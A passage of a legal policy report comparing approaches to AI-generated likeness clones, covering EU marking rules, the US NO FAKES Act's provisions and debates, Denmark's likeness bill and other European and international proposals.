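Public enforcement has barely begun in Europe. By early December 2026, days after the deadline for older tools, no authority appears to have announced a fine under Article 50. India also seems to have no reported case of a platform losing its safe harbour over a missing label. China has been more active. DLA Piper reports that platforms there have removed large amounts of content and penalised many accounts in recent crackdowns, but it gives no figures and does not separate missing labels from other violations. Abbas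 and colleagues conclude that institutions' capacity to enforce such laws matters as much as their legal powers.

### What a surviving mark can tell her

The best argument for marks is that they could identify the tool, which most victims cannot work out from the image alone. If a mark named the app, the woman in Madrid would know which operator to sue and where to look for the image maker's payment records.

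China and India require synthetic media to include information that points to the tool used to make it. The EU code only encourages companies to record the tool's name, the company and the time of generation. The European Commission also says that marking should not involve processing information about the creator. A European mark might therefore lead a person whose likeness was cloned to the tool, but it should not name the person who used it to make the clone.

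That restriction protects people with good reasons to stay anonymous, such as a satirist in a country that jails its critics. WITNESS (2026), a human rights group that works with video, objected that an earlier draft of the code gave too little guidance on personal data in signed metadata. Under the final version, companies are to leave out privacy-sensitive information unless it is strictly necessary or the user asks for it. China's combination of identity checks, reference numbers and stored records would make it easier to trace whoever made a clone, but it would also help officials find critics. The European choice seems right to me because an overly broad tool for catching cloners would also expose many other people.

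Marks could also speed up removal. Signatories to the code must provide a free detection service that lets her download a digitally signed result with a fingerprint of the file and the time of the check. She could attach this to a removal request or court claim so that nobody has to argue about whether the video is real. The service must delete her upload immediately after the check, which matters if the video is intimate. For now, though, she may have to try several companies' detectors. Orrick gives 2 February 2027 as the code's deadline for making them work together. *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) reports that Google has already partnered with OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and others as it promotes its SynthID watermark and other transparency tools.

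Failing to find a mark would prove very little, because the maker may have erased it or used a tool that never added one. Software that looks for other traces of AI generation is not yet reliable enough to meet the legal standard, according to the European Commission's code.

### Honest users and hostile makers

Critics object that labelling laws burden people who do not intend to deceive anyone. A small advertising studio has to decide whether each retouched scene counts as a deepfake, place the icon correctly and repeat it during a long video. Someone who makes a deepfake to humiliate a colleague will not add the icon, and in the EU he usually does not have to, because the exemption for personal use covers him.

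The objection is strong against visible labels, which depend on the publisher's honesty, but weaker against marks that the tool adds automatically, which a careless or inexperienced maker will leave in place. Many people who clone a classmate or colleague use whatever app is easiest and may not know that the file carries a mark.

A more skilled maker can download a model, run it on his own computer and switch off any step that adds a mark. Article 50 applies to open-source AI systems, but not to a model or software component that is not a complete system. Even when a signatory releases a complete system, the code asks it only to advise users in the documentation not to remove metadata.

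Wider labelling could also make an unlabelled clone of the accountant more convincing. If people in Madrid get used to seeing an icon on AI-generated videos, his colleagues may assume a video without one is genuine.

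## The NO FAKES Act and a federal likeness right in the United States

The NO FAKES Act, a bill before the US Senate, would create a federal right to decide who may publish a realistic clone of one's face or voice, even if the clone is harmless and makes no money. People cloned without their consent could sue, and an honest label on the clone would be no defence, even if it satisfied a labelling law. At present, the TAKE IT DOWN Act covers only intimate images, and protection against other clones depends largely on state law.

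### Four versions in three years

A group of senators released a discussion draft of the NO FAKES Act in 2023, then introduced bills in 2024 and 2025 that did not pass. In July 2024, the US Copyright Office recommended a federal law that would protect everyone, famous or not, against the publication of unauthorised digital replicas, while leaving state laws in place.

The current bill, S. 4591, dates from 20 May 2026. Its main sponsors are Chris Coons, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican. *Congress Reintroduces the NO FAKES Act* (2026), a note by the law firm Manatt, suggests that new supporters in media and technology may give this version the best chance so far. Record companies, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, YouTube, TikTok and OpenAI back it, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Blackburn's office,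 which does not list Meta or X as supporters.

The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by voice vote on 18 June. The sponsors call the vote unanimous, although a voice vote does not record individual positions. Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt and Democrat Alex Padilla let the bill through but voiced concerns about it, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). On 24 June the committee sent an amended text to the full Senate, where it joined the calendar of bills available for debate.

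Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent on 30 September, but Cruz blocked it, as any one senator can. Coons protested that it was the most "ready-to-go" AI bill, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The Senate does not seem to have passed the bill by early December, and there was no sign of a vote in the House. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

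### What counts as a digital replica

The amended text of the U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026) gives the right to every "human being, living or dead". A clone counts as a digital replica if it meets three conditions:

1. It is newly created, computer-generated and highly realistic.
2. People can readily identify the voice or face as a particular person's.
3. That person did not actually perform or appear in it, or did, but someone has materially altered the fundamental character of the performance.

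The definition excludes cartoons and human impersonators, such as the singer in Bette Midler's case. It also excludes remixes and samples that the copyright holder has authorised. It does not require anyone to be fooled. A video can be highly realistic even if everyone knows it is fake, so the definition could cover videos like Anthony Rotondo's, which might fall outside the TAKE IT DOWN Act's criminal provisions.

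The committee added a defence for lookalikes. A publisher is not liable if the resemblance is purely coincidental and the person either lacks public recognition or has a likeness without commercial value. This is sensible for a film studio whose invented character happens to resemble a real person, but it means that a private person, unlike a film star, may have to argue about how the maker produced the clone. The woman in Madrid could answer the defence easily, because the maker used her own photographs. It would be harder for someone like the voice actor in Chengdu, whose voice resembles a synthetic one and who cannot see the training data.

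### Licences and the right after death

The right is a form of property, but a living person cannot sell it. They can only license it, for at most ten years at a time. A licence must be in writing, signed by the person and reasonably specific about the intended uses. A licence for someone under 18 needs court approval and lasts at most five years or until they turn 18, whichever comes first. None of these limits applies where a union's collective agreement on digital replicas governs the licence.

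After a licence expires, whether at the ten-year limit or earlier, the company can keep using recordings and films that already contain the clone, in any way the licence allowed. A studio could keep showing a film with an actor's clone indefinitely, but would need a new licence to put the clone in a sequel.

Heirs keep the right for ten years after the person's death. They can then renew it for five years at a time, up to a total of 70 years, if the voice or likeness was used publicly with authorisation in the previous two years. Under the amended text, a recording or film that is still on sale counts as such use. The estate of a singer whose songs are on a streaming service should therefore be able to renew easily, while an accountant's family would normally lose the right after ten years.

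### Who would have to pay

The bill would prohibit only displaying, distributing or otherwise making a replica available, so someone who makes one and keeps it private would not be liable. *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (Donaldson, 2026) describes liability for those who "produce or distribute" a replica, but the list of prohibited acts does not include production.

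A person or company that is not an online service is liable only if it knew, or deliberately avoided knowing, that the clone was unauthorised. It also escapes liability if it removes the clone as soon as feasible after finding out. If a publisher narrated a cookbook with the accountant's voice, bought from a tool operator that claimed to hold a licence, it could sell the book until she complained, then withdraw it and pay nothing. The Berlin court ordered Manfred Lehmann's opponent to pay in much the same position.

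The rules for tool operators cover only products and services that are primarily designed to clone "a specifically identified individual or individuals" without permission, have little other commercial purpose, or are marketed for cloning such people. Software sold as a copy of Arijit Singh's voice would qualify, but ClothOff might not, because it is built to undress whoever appears in a user's photograph. A victim could argue that each upload identifies a specific individual, but the operator would reply that the tool is not designed to clone anyone in particular. An operator whose tool falls outside the definition is not liable for clones merely because it supplied the tool. xAI could rely on that for images users made privately with Grok, but less easily for images that Grok's own account published on X.

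Hosts are liable only after a valid notice or a court order, unless they deliberately avoided receiving one. The injured person can claim the greater of a fixed sum or actual losses plus the defendant's profits. The fixed sums depend on who is paying:

| Defendant | For publishing a clone | For offering a prohibited tool |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | $5,000 per work | $5,000 per tool |
| Company that is not an online service | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |
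| Online service that tried in good faith to comply | $25,000 per work | $25,000 per tool |
| Online service that did not | $5,000 per display, copy or transmission, up to $750,000 per work | $750,000 per tool |

The $750,000 cited in news reports is the most that a platform ignoring the system would owe the injured person. A platform would reach that limit after 150 displays or transmissions, which could take only minutes if a court counted every viewing.

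A court could also order the defendant to stop, and award punitive damages for malicious or knowing violations. A successful claimant would recover reasonable legal fees, but a successful defendant would recover them only if the claimant sued in bad faith. Claimants would have three years to sue from when they discovered the violation or should have discovered it. The Act would take effect 180 days after becoming law and would not impose liability for anything done before it became law.

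### Notice and counter-notice

The removal procedure resembles the one for copyright. A host that mainly offers users' uploads must register an agent with the Copyright Office to receive notices. App stores, search engines and other services can register voluntarily to gain the same protection. A notice identifies the person cloned and the material, and includes a signature, contact details and a good-faith statement that the clone is unauthorised and no exception applies.

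The host then has to remove the clone "as soon as is technologically and practically feasible", with no fixed deadline, and notify both sides. Hosts of users' uploads also have a limited stay-down duty to remove later uploads that match the clone's digital fingerprint. IPWatchdog's *Senate Judiciary Moves NO FAKES Act One Step Closer to Passage* (2026) notes that the bill otherwise rules out any duty to monitor. Fingerprint matching may miss cropped or recoloured copies like those Meta had to find in Eckart von Hirschhausen's case.

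In the 2026 version, the sponsors added a counter-notice that the uploader can send. The uploader must state under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake, give an address, and sign on paper in front of a notary. Donaldson writes that the content then returns after 14 days unless the complainant sues, but the bill does not require the host to restore it and only sets out what happens if the host "opts to" do so.

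Anyone who knowingly sends a false notice or counter-notice is liable for at least $25,000. A sender who doesn't consider in good faith whether it is true counts as knowing that it is false.

### Exceptions and state laws

The bill exempts several uses of a clone:

- genuine news, public affairs and sports coverage to which the clone is relevant
- documentaries and historical or biographical works, unless they give the false impression that the person really took part
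- genuine commentary, criticism, scholarship, satire or parody that is "consistent with the public interest"
- fleeting or negligible uses
- advertisements for any of these works, if the clone is relevant to the work's subject

None of the exceptions applies to a clone that depicts sexually explicit conduct, so the maker of a pornographic deepfake of a politician could not defend it as satire.

The bill would generally replace state claims over digital replicas in "expressive works", such as films and songs. But state laws that existed on 2 January 2025 would survive, including Tennessee's ELVIS Act and New York's Civil Rights Law. So would state statutes on sexual or election-related replicas, whenever they were passed. A claimant like Paul Lehrman could therefore use the federal right alongside his New York claims, and the federal claim would not require him to show that a clone was used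 for advertising or trade.

### A clone made in Manila and seen in Madrid

A foreigner could hold the right. The bill's definition of an individual does not require citizenship, residence or fame, and the right does not depend on whether the person's own country protects Americans in return. The woman in Madrid, an accountant, would have the same right as an actress in Los Angeles. The fixed sums would help her more than they would help the actress, because she could claim $5,000 from the maker without proving the value of her likeness.

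Whether the right covers what happened to her is less certain. The liability clause applies to conduct "affecting interstate or foreign commerce" or using the means of such commerce, and posting a video on an American platform seems to qualify. But the clause on who may sue mentions only interstate commerce. A defendant could argue that Congress meant to exclude purely foreign events, although the mismatch may just be careless drafting.

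The presumption against applying American statutes abroad is another obstacle. It limited the Lanham Act in *Abitron* even though that Act covers all commerce that Congress can regulate. The broad wording of the NO FAKES Act may not overcome the presumption either, so the result would depend on what happened inside the United States.

She has a good argument if Americans watched the video. In 2018 a federal appeals court in Washington held that a Polish broadcaster had infringed American copyrights by streaming programmes from Poland to viewers in the United States. By the same reasoning, a maker in Manila displays a clone in the United States when someone in Chicago plays it. Because the fixed sum is per work, she would not have to separate the harm done by American viewers from the harm done by her colleagues. If only people in Madrid watched, her claim against the maker would be much weaker,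 but her claim against the host would still have some basis because its staff probably decided in California to ignore her notice.

A court would also need jurisdiction over the maker. A federal right helps slightly, because a federal procedural rule lets courts consider a foreign defendant's contacts with the whole country if no single state has jurisdiction. This could help against an app company with a few subscribers in each of many states, but it does little against someone who posted one video for an audience in Madrid.

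The counter-notice might have solved this problem, but the committee's amendment weakened it. In the May text, an uploader with a foreign address had to consent to the jurisdiction of any federal district where the platform could be found, as under the copyright rules. The amended text changes this to any district where the uploader can be found. An uploader who never leaves Manila can't be found in any federal district, so his consent apparently has no effect. This looks like a drafting error, and restoring the earlier wording would correct it.

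#### Finding the maker

A subpoena under the bill would be a quicker way to identify him than an application under section 1782. She would give a court clerk a copy of her notice, a draft subpoena and a sworn declaration. If the papers were in order, the clerk would have to issue the subpoena without a judge's approval, and the host would have to hand over what it knows about his identity. He or the host could still ask a judge to cancel the subpoena, for example by arguing that he is a satirist with a right to anonymity.

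She must swear to use the subpoenaed information only to protect her rights under the Act, so using it to sue him in Spain under Spanish law would be risky. She would do better to apply under section 1782 for that. The subpoena also works only against an "online service" as the bill defines the term. Internet providers would not normally qualify, and the definition expressly excludes sites whose main function is to offer prohibited cloning tools. The drafters presumably meant to deny those sites the safe harbour, but the exclusion also puts their payment records beyond the subpoena.

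#### Suing the host

The bill removes the Section 230 defence for claims under the new right by classifying the Act as an intellectual property law. Section 230's exception for intellectual property would apply even in California, where John Suddeth's state-law publicity claims against Meta failed. Under the federal right, he would have had to show that Meta failed to act on a valid notice from him, rather than that it helped to write the scam advertisements.

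For the woman in Madrid, this is the most valuable part of the bill. If a US platform ignored her notice, she could sue it in the United States for at least $25,000, recover her legal fees if she won, and collect from its assets there. She would not need an American court to recognise a Spanish judgment, so the SPEECH Act would not apply. Section 230 might still defeat any claim she added under Spanish law.

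If the platform does respond, it may not remove the video everywhere. The bill lets a host either remove a clone or "disable access" to it, without specifying for whom. A platform might block the video only in the United States and argue that it had complied, though her colleagues could still watch it. A court could reject that reading, but a foreign victim of an intimate deepfake is safer relying on the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which plainly requires platforms to "remove" it.

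### Would platforms remove too much?

Amy Bos of NetChoice, a technology industry group, told Roll Call that the bill gives platforms "a dangerous financial incentive" to remove lawful content. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made a similar argument in a joint letter, which warned that the bill would extend many of the worst features of copyright takedowns to far more speech and give complainants a "heckler's veto".

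The sponsors responded with the counter-notice, and the penalty for false notices is tougher than its copyright equivalent. Someone who demands the removal of an obvious parody without considering the parody exception risks a $25,000 penalty. That should deter a record company's lawyers, but it will have less effect on a complainant abroad, who may be as hard to sue as the person in Manila who cloned the woman's likeness.

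The counter-notice protects speakers poorly, and Bos is right to call the procedure unworkable for ordinary users. A teenager who made a joke video is unlikely to visit a notary and disclose a home address to the politician he mocked. Even if he does, the host can leave the video down. If the host chooses to restore it, he must still wait at least 14 days, which is long enough to keep a satirical video offline for the last two weeks of an election campaign.

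Under the bill, a platform that reasonably believes a video is not a digital replica owes only actual damages if a court disagrees. This protection does not cover a reasonable belief that a replica is parody or news. That judgment is harder, and political speech depends on it. Until Congress extends the protection, a cautious platform will remove the parody.

### The First Amendment objection

On the Senate floor, Cruz asked whether the bill could apply to the AI videos that Donald Trump shares or to satire by *The Onion*. Lee had warned in committee that it might "inadvertently chill free speech". Blackburn replied that the bill does not threaten speech and targets online scams that would clearly be illegal offline.

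Her reply describes the bill's purpose better than its scope, because the right also covers clones that defraud nobody. The satire exception is a better answer to Cruz and would protect most of what *The Onion* publishes. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that the exceptions form a closed list, so speech that fits none of them is left unprotected. It adds that the First Amendment does not require speech to be "bona fide" or "consistent with the public interest", and that an offended person can always claim that criticism is neither.

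If a comedian used a realistic clone of a senator to tell jokes about airline food, a judge might not treat the sketch as satire or parody, because it comments on nothing the senator has done. The comedian could still raise a First Amendment defense, since a statute cannot override the Constitution. But he would have to pay to litigate it, and if he won he would recover his fees only if the senator had sued in bad faith. The Copyright Office had recommended that courts weigh free speech case by case, without a fixed list of exemptions. Adding a general exception for speech the First Amendment protects would address much of the free speech objection with little harm to victims. The bill currently includes such wording only for cloned music in films and other audiovisual works.

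Critics have had more success on narrower points. The Library Copyright Alliance's *NO FAKES Letter* (2025) asked for libraries to be excluded from liability, and the 2026 version excludes many nonprofit libraries and archives. The alliance also wanted "education" added to the protected purposes, but the sponsors instead exempted accredited nonprofit schools and universities acting without a commercial aim. Padilla was concerned about video games, among other services, and the amended text exempts characters that players create or customise from the rules on user uploads. The bill still does not create a uniform national standard, as NetChoice complained, but this mostly helps people whose likeness has been cloned, because they keep their existing state claims.

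### Signing a replica away

If people can license the right to their likeness, companies can ask them to give it up. In a letter published by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025), civil society groups warned that under the 2025 bill, ordinary people, performers and their heirs could lose control over rights they already have.

The amended text prevents the right to a person's voice and likeness from passing to anyone else during their life through bankruptcy, debt collection or a court order. If Linnea Sage went bankrupt, her creditors could not take the right to her voice. The bill does not settle what happens to a licence when the company holding it goes bankrupt, as Lovo did. A liquidator might try to sell the licence to a company the actor has never heard of.

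The bill's ten-year limit on licences and its requirement that they describe the intended uses are useful, but a person with little bargaining power can still sign a bad licence. A young singer could grant a label exclusive control over every clone of her voice for ten years, and nothing in the bill prevents the label from asking her to renew. Record companies can also sue in their own right over clones of artists who have exclusive contracts with them. Union members have more protection because they can bargain collectively over replicas.

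People without a union or lawyer face a simpler risk. American law generally accepts a click as a signature, so an app could put a ten-year licence in its terms of service, describe the uses in a paragraph few people read, and claim to have met every requirement. A judge might find the description too vague or the term unfair. Requiring a separate signature for any digital replica licence would make users more likely to notice what they were agreeing to.

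## Denmark's likeness bill and the proposals for a European or international right

Denmark's government wants to make it unlawful to publish a realistic clone of anyone without their consent, even if the person is not famous and the clone is harmless. The NO FAKES Act would create a similar right in the United States, with fixed damages for people who win in court. The Danish plan is more modest and is mainly meant to give victims a simple legal ground for getting a clone taken down.

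The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, was due to introduce the bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to the Danish newspaper B.T. (*Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer*, 2026). Parliament does not seem to have voted on it by early December. The bill follows the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which Denmark sent to the European Commission a year earlier. Both versions include a right for everyone, an extra right for performers and an exception for satire. The section numbers and detailed definitions in this report come from the earlier draft, and the government may have changed some of them after the Commission criticised that draft.

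### A right for everyone and a right for performers

Section 73a would let people decide whether others may publish realistic digital imitations of their physical characteristics, such as their appearance, voice and movements. An imitation of a distinctive voice alone can qualify if listeners could mistake it for the real person. The victim would not have to prove that the publisher meant harm or made money.

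Section 65a protects a performance rather than the person who gives it. It covers performances by actors and musicians, and by artists such as acrobats who do not perform a written or composed work. *Deepfakes* (Mathiasen, Stilhoff and Bay, 2025) mentions David Bateson, who voices the main character in the computer game *Hitman*. More than 7,500 people used a clone of his voice before the Danish Rights Alliance got it removed. Section 73a would cover such a clone because the voice is recognisably his, and section 65a might also cover it if it imitated his performance in the role.

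| | Section 73a | Section 65a |
|---|---|---|
| **What it protects** | A person's appearance, voice and other physical characteristics | A performer's or artist's performance |
| **Who can use it** | Everyone, including foreigners | Nationals and residents of the European Economic Area |
| **After death** | 50 years | 50 years |
| **Compensation** | General Danish law | The Copyright Act's own rules |
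| **Criminal penalty** | None | None |

Section 86a extends the general right to all natural persons, so the woman in Madrid would have it whatever her nationality. The performers' right is limited to performers with a connection to the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), so an American singer who lives in Los Angeles could object to a clone of her face or voice but not to an imitation of her performance as such.

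Denmark can probably exclude her without breaking a treaty. The main treaties on performers' rights require countries to treat each other's performers equally only for the rights those treaties list, and the ministry notes that no copyright treaty covers imitation.

The Danish draft would protect a person's likeness for 50 years after death, which is longer than the ten years for which German heirs control commercial use and shorter than California's 70. The ministry reasons that clones of dead people can offend their relatives and spread misinformation. Unlike the NO FAKES Act, the draft does not require heirs to show recent public use of the likeness, so it would protect the families of people who were never famous for as long as those of celebrities.

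### When a clone is realistic enough

A clone is "realistic" under the draft only if people are likely to confuse it with the real person. According to the ministry, the law may still cover a video that gives the person discreet fangs or elf ears, but might not cover one that gives them neon green skin and pink eyes. It would not cover a digital drawing or painting, because nobody would mistake it for reality.

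This test leaves a serious gap. In the ministry's view, a clone clearly labelled as computer-generated does not immediately create enough risk of confusion to qualify. The maker of the video that shows the woman in Madrid drunk at her desk could add a prominent "AI" label and argue that section 73a did not apply. He could do this even after her first complaint, and somebody else could crop the label out before reposting the video.

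The European Commission objected to this in its comments of 3 February 2026, telling Denmark that a label required by the AI Act should not affect whether a clone is judged to resemble someone or to be likely to cause confusion, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission issued opinion on Danish Bill amending Copyright Act* (2026). The Commission is right, because a duty meant to inform viewers should not deprive the person shown of a remedy. The NO FAKES Act is better on this point because it rules out an honest label as a defence.

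The draft also covers only publication. Mathiasen and colleagues call it "a publication restriction rather than a creation ban" and note that it does not address the responsibility of the AI services that make the clones. The new rights would therefore not apply to a company like ClothOff, or to someone who makes a clone and keeps it private.

Danish criminal law already fills part of that gap. Under section 264e of the Criminal Code, it is an offence to make, without justification, sexual material that improperly manipulates someone else's appearance, even if the maker never shares it. The maximum sentence is normally six months in prison. But victims usually have to bring the prosecution themselves, and public prosecutors take over only in certain cases and only at the victim's request.

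### Satire and who judges it

Section 73a exempts clones that are mainly caricature, satire, parody, pastiche, or criticism of power or society. The exemption does not cover misinformation that could seriously endanger other people's rights or essential interests, such as their health, privacy, reputation or property. The October 2026 bill has a similar limit, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people’s faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026).

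A court would look at how convincing the clone is, what the person says and does in it, and whether the scene could really have happened. A video of the prime minister riding a dragon through Copenhagen would be safe, but one of her calmly announcing the abolition of a public holiday would be harder to judge, even on a comedy account. Two opposition parties have already posted a deepfake of the prime minister, Mette Frederiksen, on X.

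Justitia, a Danish think tank, worried that this limit would leave satirists unsure what they may publish, because Danish law has no clear definition of "misinformation". A member of parliament put this objection to the minister in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del*, a record of committee questions, and asked whether the government had documented any deepfake that had threatened Danish democracy.

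Stampe accepts that it will be hard to tell when satire is only an excuse, and she wants the courts to decide. She told B.T. that someone had turned a photograph from her own profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She found it deeply intrusive, even if the video ended with the word "satire" or came from a satirical page.

Platforms would usually decide first, because the bill is supposed to make them act quickly, and most people whose joke is removed will not go to court to restore it. A moderator in Dublin or Manila would have to judge whether a Danish political joke is mainly satire, whether it is also misinformation, and how much danger it poses. Parliament could make the rule clearer for both sides by requiring proof that viewers had taken the clone for real, or by confining the limit to particular harms such as fraud and danger to health.

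### Reporting a clone to a platform

The government designed the new rights to work through the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). It sets out the plan in the Danish Ministry of Culture's *Værn mod deling af digitale efterligninger af personlige kendetegn* (2025), the political agreement behind the bill. Publishing a clone without consent would become unlawful in Denmark, so it would count as illegal content that anyone can report. The process would work like this:

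1. The person shown reports the clone to the host and explains that it is a realistic imitation made public without her consent.
2. The host decides whether the clone is unlawful in Denmark, including whether the satire exemption applies.
3. If the clone is clearly unlawful and the host leaves it up, the host can lose its safe harbour. Regulators can also fine it for failing in its duties under the DSA.
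4. The person can ask a Danish court to order the clone's removal.

The new right would mainly make the first step, notifying the platform, easier. A DSA notice must contain a precise and sufficiently substantiated explanation of why the content is illegal (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). At present, a Danish accountant who finds a harmless-looking clone of herself has to rely on data protection law or on unwritten principles from court decisions. One principle requires consent for the commercial use of a person's picture, and another allows compensation when publication of the picture is unlawful, depending on the circumstances. A platform's moderators are unlikely to know these principles, whereas section 73a would let her cite one sentence of a statute.

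This advantage is smaller in Spain, where a statute already protects the image of the woman in Madrid. It would be larger in the United Kingdom, which has no general image right, if Parliament adopted a similar law.

Performers would get stronger help because the Danish rules implementing Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive would apply to section 65a, according to the European Commission's *Notification of a draft text from a Member State* (2025). Article 17 makes large content-sharing platforms liable for unlicensed user uploads unless they make best efforts to keep them off their sites. An actor who supplied the necessary information could therefore expect YouTube to look for new copies. The accountant would have to report the clone under the ordinary DSA system, and the bill itself gives the platform no new duty to search for copies.

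#### Hidden in Denmark, visible elsewhere

The political agreement states that the rules apply only in Denmark, so a platform can take down a clone there while people in other countries still see it. For example, a Dane whose face appears in a fake advertisement could get it hidden in Denmark but not necessarily in Sweden.

The woman in Madrid could use section 73a to get her video hidden from a client in Denmark, but she would still need Spanish law to protect her at home. The Danish right could help a foreigner whose career depends on a Danish audience. For most other people abroad, using it would just mean sending an extra notice.

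The draft does not apply in Greenland or the Faroe Islands, although the government can extend it to Greenland by royal decree. The gap matters because one of Stampe's own examples was that hundreds of false posts about Greenland had misused Karsten Hønge, a politician from the Socialist People's Party.

### The money a victim could claim

Neither right carries a criminal penalty. *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, by the law firm Lindahl, explains that the injured person has to bring a civil case. The court can order the clone removed from a platform and copies recalled, destroyed or handed over.

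A performer can claim compensation under the Copyright Act, including a reasonable fee for the use, similar to the notional licence fee Manfred Lehmann received in Berlin. The accountant would have to use Denmark's general rules on compensation, which, according to the agreement, may allow it depending on the circumstances. The draft has no fixed minimum award like the $5,000 in the NO FAKES Act. If the clone cost the accountant no income, she might spend more on a lawyer than she could recover.

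A claimant would still face the usual difficulties of pursuing a maker abroad. The Danish Ministry of Culture says that the general rules on jurisdiction and choice of law would apply to section 73a. If the maker lives in Manila, the claimant would still have to identify him, bring him to court and persuade a Philippine judge to collect any money awarded.

The Danish government's focus on platforms is sensible because few victims could collect damages from people abroad who make the clones, even if the bill promised large awards. But removing a clone does not compensate a victim who has lost a client or a job because of it.

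### Two missed starting dates

Nine parties agreed on the plan on 26 June 2025, so it had broad support from the beginning. It has moved more slowly than its supporters expected:

| Date | Step | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| July to August 2025 | Public consultation | 31 March 2026 |
| 31 October 2025 | Draft sent to the European Commission | 1 July 2026 |
| 3 February 2026 | Commission comments | 1 July 2026 |
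| 8 October 2026 | New bill | New year |

The first date comes from the European Audiovisual Observatory, which noted that the government had not yet presented the bill to parliament. In June 2026, *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026), an EU guide for small businesses from IP Helpdesk, still gave 1 July as the expected start date.

Denmark had to submit its draft to the European Commission because EU countries must do so for certain rules that affect online services. The Commission cannot use comments of this kind to veto a draft, but the country must take them into account as far as possible.

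The Commission also questioned how the performers' right in section 65a fits with the rights that EU law already gives performers, and why it should last for 50 years after death. Under EU law, the term of a performer's rights normally runs from the performance or its publication. An actor who died decades after making a film might therefore have longer protection against a clone of his performance than against copies of the film.

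The Commission was also concerned that section 65a would extend platforms' liability. *EU asks Denmark to revise deepfake draft law* (Preiss, 2026) questions more broadly whether intellectual property law is the right tool for protecting personal characteristics.

### Why copyright?

Bernt Hugenholtz, a Dutch copyright scholar, had made that objection in an August 2025 blog post about the Danish and Dutch drafts, titled "Right idea, wrong legal framework". A Danish member of parliament took it up in Folketinget's *Kulturudvalget (KUU) Alm. del* (2025), asking the minister to explain an apparent paradox. Copyright traditionally helps people share and exploit creative work through licences and payment, whereas the Danish bill is supposed to stop people from sharing clones.

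In the draft, the ministry gives largely practical reasons for putting the general right in the Copyright Act. The right is closely related to the performers' right, and the Act already governs much of the material from which people make clones, such as photographs and films. Mathiasen and colleagues add that this placement does not make the right a copyright.

That answer works for an actor, whose performances the Act already protects. It is much less convincing for an accountant, who did not create her face and does not want a licence fee for a video that humiliates her. The draft partly reflects this difference by excluding section 73a from the collective licences that Danish copyright organisations can grant, because personal characteristics are so closely linked to the person. But it lets people transfer consent and the right to later use of a clone by agreement, and section 73a sets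 no maximum period like the ten years in the NO FAKES Act.

The choice of statute could also matter when a victim sues across borders. Copyright owners cannot use the centre-of-interests rule from *eDate*. In *Pinckney* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that if a copyright owner sues in a country only because people there can buy the infringing product online, she can claim only for the damage in that country. If a court treated section 73a as copyright, a Danish victim could lose the right to sue at home for all her damage.

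She could reasonably reply that the Danish provision protects a person's identity, wherever parliament puts it, and that the ministry presents it as a supplement to Denmark's unwritten personality rights. Parliament could avoid the argument by stating in the bill that section 73a is a personality right.

The Michigan experiment on X tested notices under US copyright law, so it does not show that platforms would respond as quickly to notices under a Danish likeness right. Putting the right in Denmark's Copyright Act does not make it copyright under American law.

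Hugenholtz's criticism is therefore fair, but parliament can correct the flaw without giving up the right. The exemption for labelled clones would do more immediate damage.

### Other proposals in Europe

Olson (2026) suggests in *Denmark's unique deepfake law*, an article sponsored by the intellectual property firm Zacco, that others may follow Denmark in adopting similar protections. So far, European countries are taking different approaches.

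The Dutch draft that Hugenholtz criticised also borrows from copyright. It would protect people against deepfakes through a neighbouring right, like those held by performers and record producers. The draft does not seem to have become law by early December 2026. Even if the Netherlands and Denmark both adopted their drafts, a person cloned across the EU would still have to check different definitions, exceptions and remedies in each country.

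France and Italy have relied more on criminal law. IP Helpdesk explains that France punishes publishing an AI-generated imitation of someone's image or words without their consent, unless it is obvious or expressly stated that the content is artificial. Like the Danish draft, this rule encourages publishers to label such content. France has a separate offence for sexual deepfakes, and Italy's 2025 AI law punishes the unlawful publication of AI-generated or altered content.

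In Britain, the performers' union Equity has campaigned for a right over one's image and voice. In a consultation on copyright and AI that opened in December 2024, the government asked whether existing law on digital replicas was adequate, but Parliament does not appear to have created a new right since. A British personality right would make the most difference to private people, who cannot sue for passing off, but it would not make an English judgment easier to enforce in the Philippines or California.

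In March 2026, the European Parliament called for protection against AI-generated imitations in a non-binding resolution on copyright and generative AI. Only the Commission can normally propose an EU law, and it has shown little enthusiasm for a new intellectual property right. The AI Act already covers labels, the DSA covers content removal and the GDPR covers personal data, so the Commission could argue that authorities should enforce those laws properly first.

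That argument has some force, because a new right would not speed up the Commission's case against X. But none of the three laws gives everyone in the EU the same claim for compensation over the same clone. Data protection law comes closest, but it may not bind someone outside Europe who makes a clone. A short EU law that defined an unlawful clone and set a minimum remedy would close that gap without borrowing from copyright.

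### What a treaty would have to settle

Countries could negotiate an international right at the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency. Its members have discussed generative AI but do not seem to be negotiating a treaty on likeness. WIPO's Beijing Treaty of 2012 lets performers object to changes to their recorded performances that would harm their reputation. This helps little against a clone that performs something entirely new, and the treaty does not protect people who are not performers.

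European human rights law offers a better starting point for private people. In *Reklos and Davourlis v. Greece* (2009), a photographer at a clinic took pictures of a newborn baby without the parents' consent. The European Court of Human Rights held that Greek courts had failed to protect the baby's private life, although nobody had published the pictures. The court treated control over one's image as essential to personal development. Its rulings bind the 46 members of the Council of Europe, including Spain and the United Kingdom, but not the United States or the Philippines.

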